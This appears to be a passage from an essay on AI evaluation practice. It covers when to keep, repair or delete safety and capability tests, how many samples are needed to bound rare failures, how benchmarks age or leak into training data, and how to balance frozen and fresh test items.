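Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, separate harms that a company can reasonably price from those it can't. Their measure of a deployed system's net value is

U − λ(C + ΣpₖLₖ).

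U is the value of the requests the system completes correctly, C is the cost of running it (including retries and human review), pₖ is the chance of failure k, Lₖ is the damage that failure does, and λ converts costs into units of value. Severe harms, such as a dangerous clinical error, stay out of the sum. The system must instead keep pₖ for each of them below a fixed limit εₖ, however much value it delivers. The paper is a conceptual proposal with no experiments, and it isn't about pruning, but the same separation makes sense for a battery. A developer can weigh the cost of a second maths test against the risk of missing a small decline, but shouldn't make that trade for a test of whether the model helps someone build a weapon.

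A proxy also can't show that a rare failure stays below its limit. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is under one in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 independent answers without a failure. It can't reach that total by adding up small samples from successive checkpoints, because the model changes between them. A developer can keep such an evaluation without running it on every checkpoint. A study with human experts might run only before releases, with a short automated test in the core.

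When every model scores zero on an evaluation, the developer should first check that the tasks work. Anthropic warns that if a frontier model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is usually broken. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. One grader expected 96.124991… and rejected 96.12. After staff fixed problems like this and gave the model a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%. A broken test of a dangerous capability is worse than a broken coding test, because its zeros look like evidence that the model is safe. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for each task to prove that the task is solvable and that the graders accept a correct answer.

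If the tasks work, zero scores are a reason to keep them, as AISI's experience with Zero Energy showed. A few attempts per checkpoint may be enough to notice a large jump. Ten failures in ten independent attempts at one task rule out a success rate above about 26%, with 95% confidence. Ling and colleagues suggest that revised benchmarks could drop items that barely distinguish between models. That makes sense for ranking models, but in a test of dangerous capabilities it could remove the tasks that no model has solved yet.

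A developer whose published framework requires an evaluation has promised to run it, even if its results correlate with another test's. If the evaluation has become useless, the developer can change the framework publicly and explain why.

### The case for deletion

Skipped evaluations cost almost nothing to store, but they stop working if nobody maintains them. Software updates break harnesses, and grading errors can go unnoticed for a long time. METR found tasks in its benchmark that asked agents to reach a stated score but gave credit only for exceeding it. Claude models followed the instructions and lost points, while models that ignored the stated target did better. An error like this could make a checkpoint look worse because it had become better at following instructions.

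Reference answers go out of date too. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that between 24% and 64% of the time-sensitive questions in the benchmarks it examined were outdated by July 2025. BoolQ, the set of yes-or-no questions that the Olmo developers dropped for other reasons, had the highest share. Suppose 24 of an evaluation's 100 time-sensitive questions have outdated reference answers, and the old checkpoint gave all 24 of those answers. If the new checkpoint has learned the current answers to 12 of those questions, its score falls by 12 points even though it has become more accurate.

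Public items can also leak into training data. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks. One considered a prompt valid only until its author shares it with anyone, and estimated an "expiration date" for each dataset he published. A leaked evaluation may keep producing high scores after the ability it tests has declined, because the model has memorized the answers.

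That interviewee was the only one of the five who updated his benchmark. The others had no plans to, mainly because it took too much time and money and brought little reward. One had meant to maintain his but lost the incentive because he couldn't tell whether anyone was using it. The five were recruited largely through the researchers' own contacts and can't represent the field, but a developer that relies on a public safety benchmark shouldn't assume that its authors are still repairing it. At Anthropic, dedicated teams maintain the shared infrastructure, while subject experts and product teams write most of the tasks and run the evaluations.

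A pruned evaluation also becomes harder to use when a provider withdraws the language model that graded earlier checkpoints, because the developer can't compare new grades with old ones. If the developer has stored the old answers, the new judge can grade them again, which costs much less than rerunning an agent. Ling and colleagues recommend assessing any such change of method separately from the effect of running fewer items.

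This upkeep takes staff time, and an unmaintained evaluation can be worse than none if it causes false alarms or false confidence. Running a skipped evaluation on an old checkpoint before using it again is an inexpensive safeguard. The checkpoint is fixed, so if its score has changed by more than chance would explain, the test has changed. This check won't reveal outdated answers or leaks, so someone also has to read a sample of the items and responses.

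*Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) lists reasons to retire a benchmark, including saturation, a high rate of labelling errors and changes in the meaning of its terms. It treats them as flexible guidance to be developed through precedent. For regression testing, saturation is the weakest of these reasons. Labelling errors are a stronger reason, but sometimes removing a few items is enough. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that item-level results help researchers find contaminated or outdated items. Writing replacement items by hand is slow and expensive, and researchers have questioned the quality of items that language models write.

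Deleting a test from the battery makes sense when its items can't be fixed or when it measures only things the developer no longer cares about. The developer should still keep the old items and results, because it may later want to check whether the deleted test would have caught a regression.

### Frozen and fresh items

A developer that keeps an evaluation for years also has to decide whether to keep the same items. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, recommends a frozen regression suite for products such as an assistant in a clinical research platform. The suite is a compact set of important cases and past failures that runs automatically whenever the model, the prompts or the underlying documents change. Its checks allow different wording but flag new factual errors or weaker refusals. Zhou also recommends adding tests based on successful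 attacks, because a fixed set becomes outdated.

Abbas and colleagues pair a permanent regression set with a fresh one that reflects changes in what people ask. They also propose a measure of drift between versions:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)].

Here gₜ(x) is the type of action that version t takes on request x, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. Suppose that, out of 1,000 requests, a new version declines 30 that the old one answered and answers 10 that the old one declined. The decline rate rises by only 2 percentage points, but D is 4%, and staff can read the 40 changed cases to see which got worse. D can't detect when a correct answer becomes wrong, because both count as answering, so Abbas and colleagues recommend scoring correctness as well.

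Fresh items reduce the risk of leaks, but *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) notes that developers must then balance comparability over time against cost. If the old checkpoint answered last year's questions and the new one answers this year's, a lower score may only mean that the new questions are harder. Running both checkpoints on the fresh items solves this but requires a second run.

Replacing only some of the items at each release takes fewer resources. If a developer replaces 100 of 500 items, consecutive releases still share 400. If 15% of results change between versions, comparing the releases on the shared items raises the minimum detectable change only from 4.9 to 5.4 percentage points.

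Ling and colleagues propose refreshing compressed benchmarks too, periodically or continuously, when the benchmarks no longer cover the range of abilities or separate models well. They still expect researchers to run full benchmarks for formal reporting. A refresh meant to separate strong models will tend to replace the items that all of them solve. For regression testing, the developer should move those items into the frozen set instead of discarding them.
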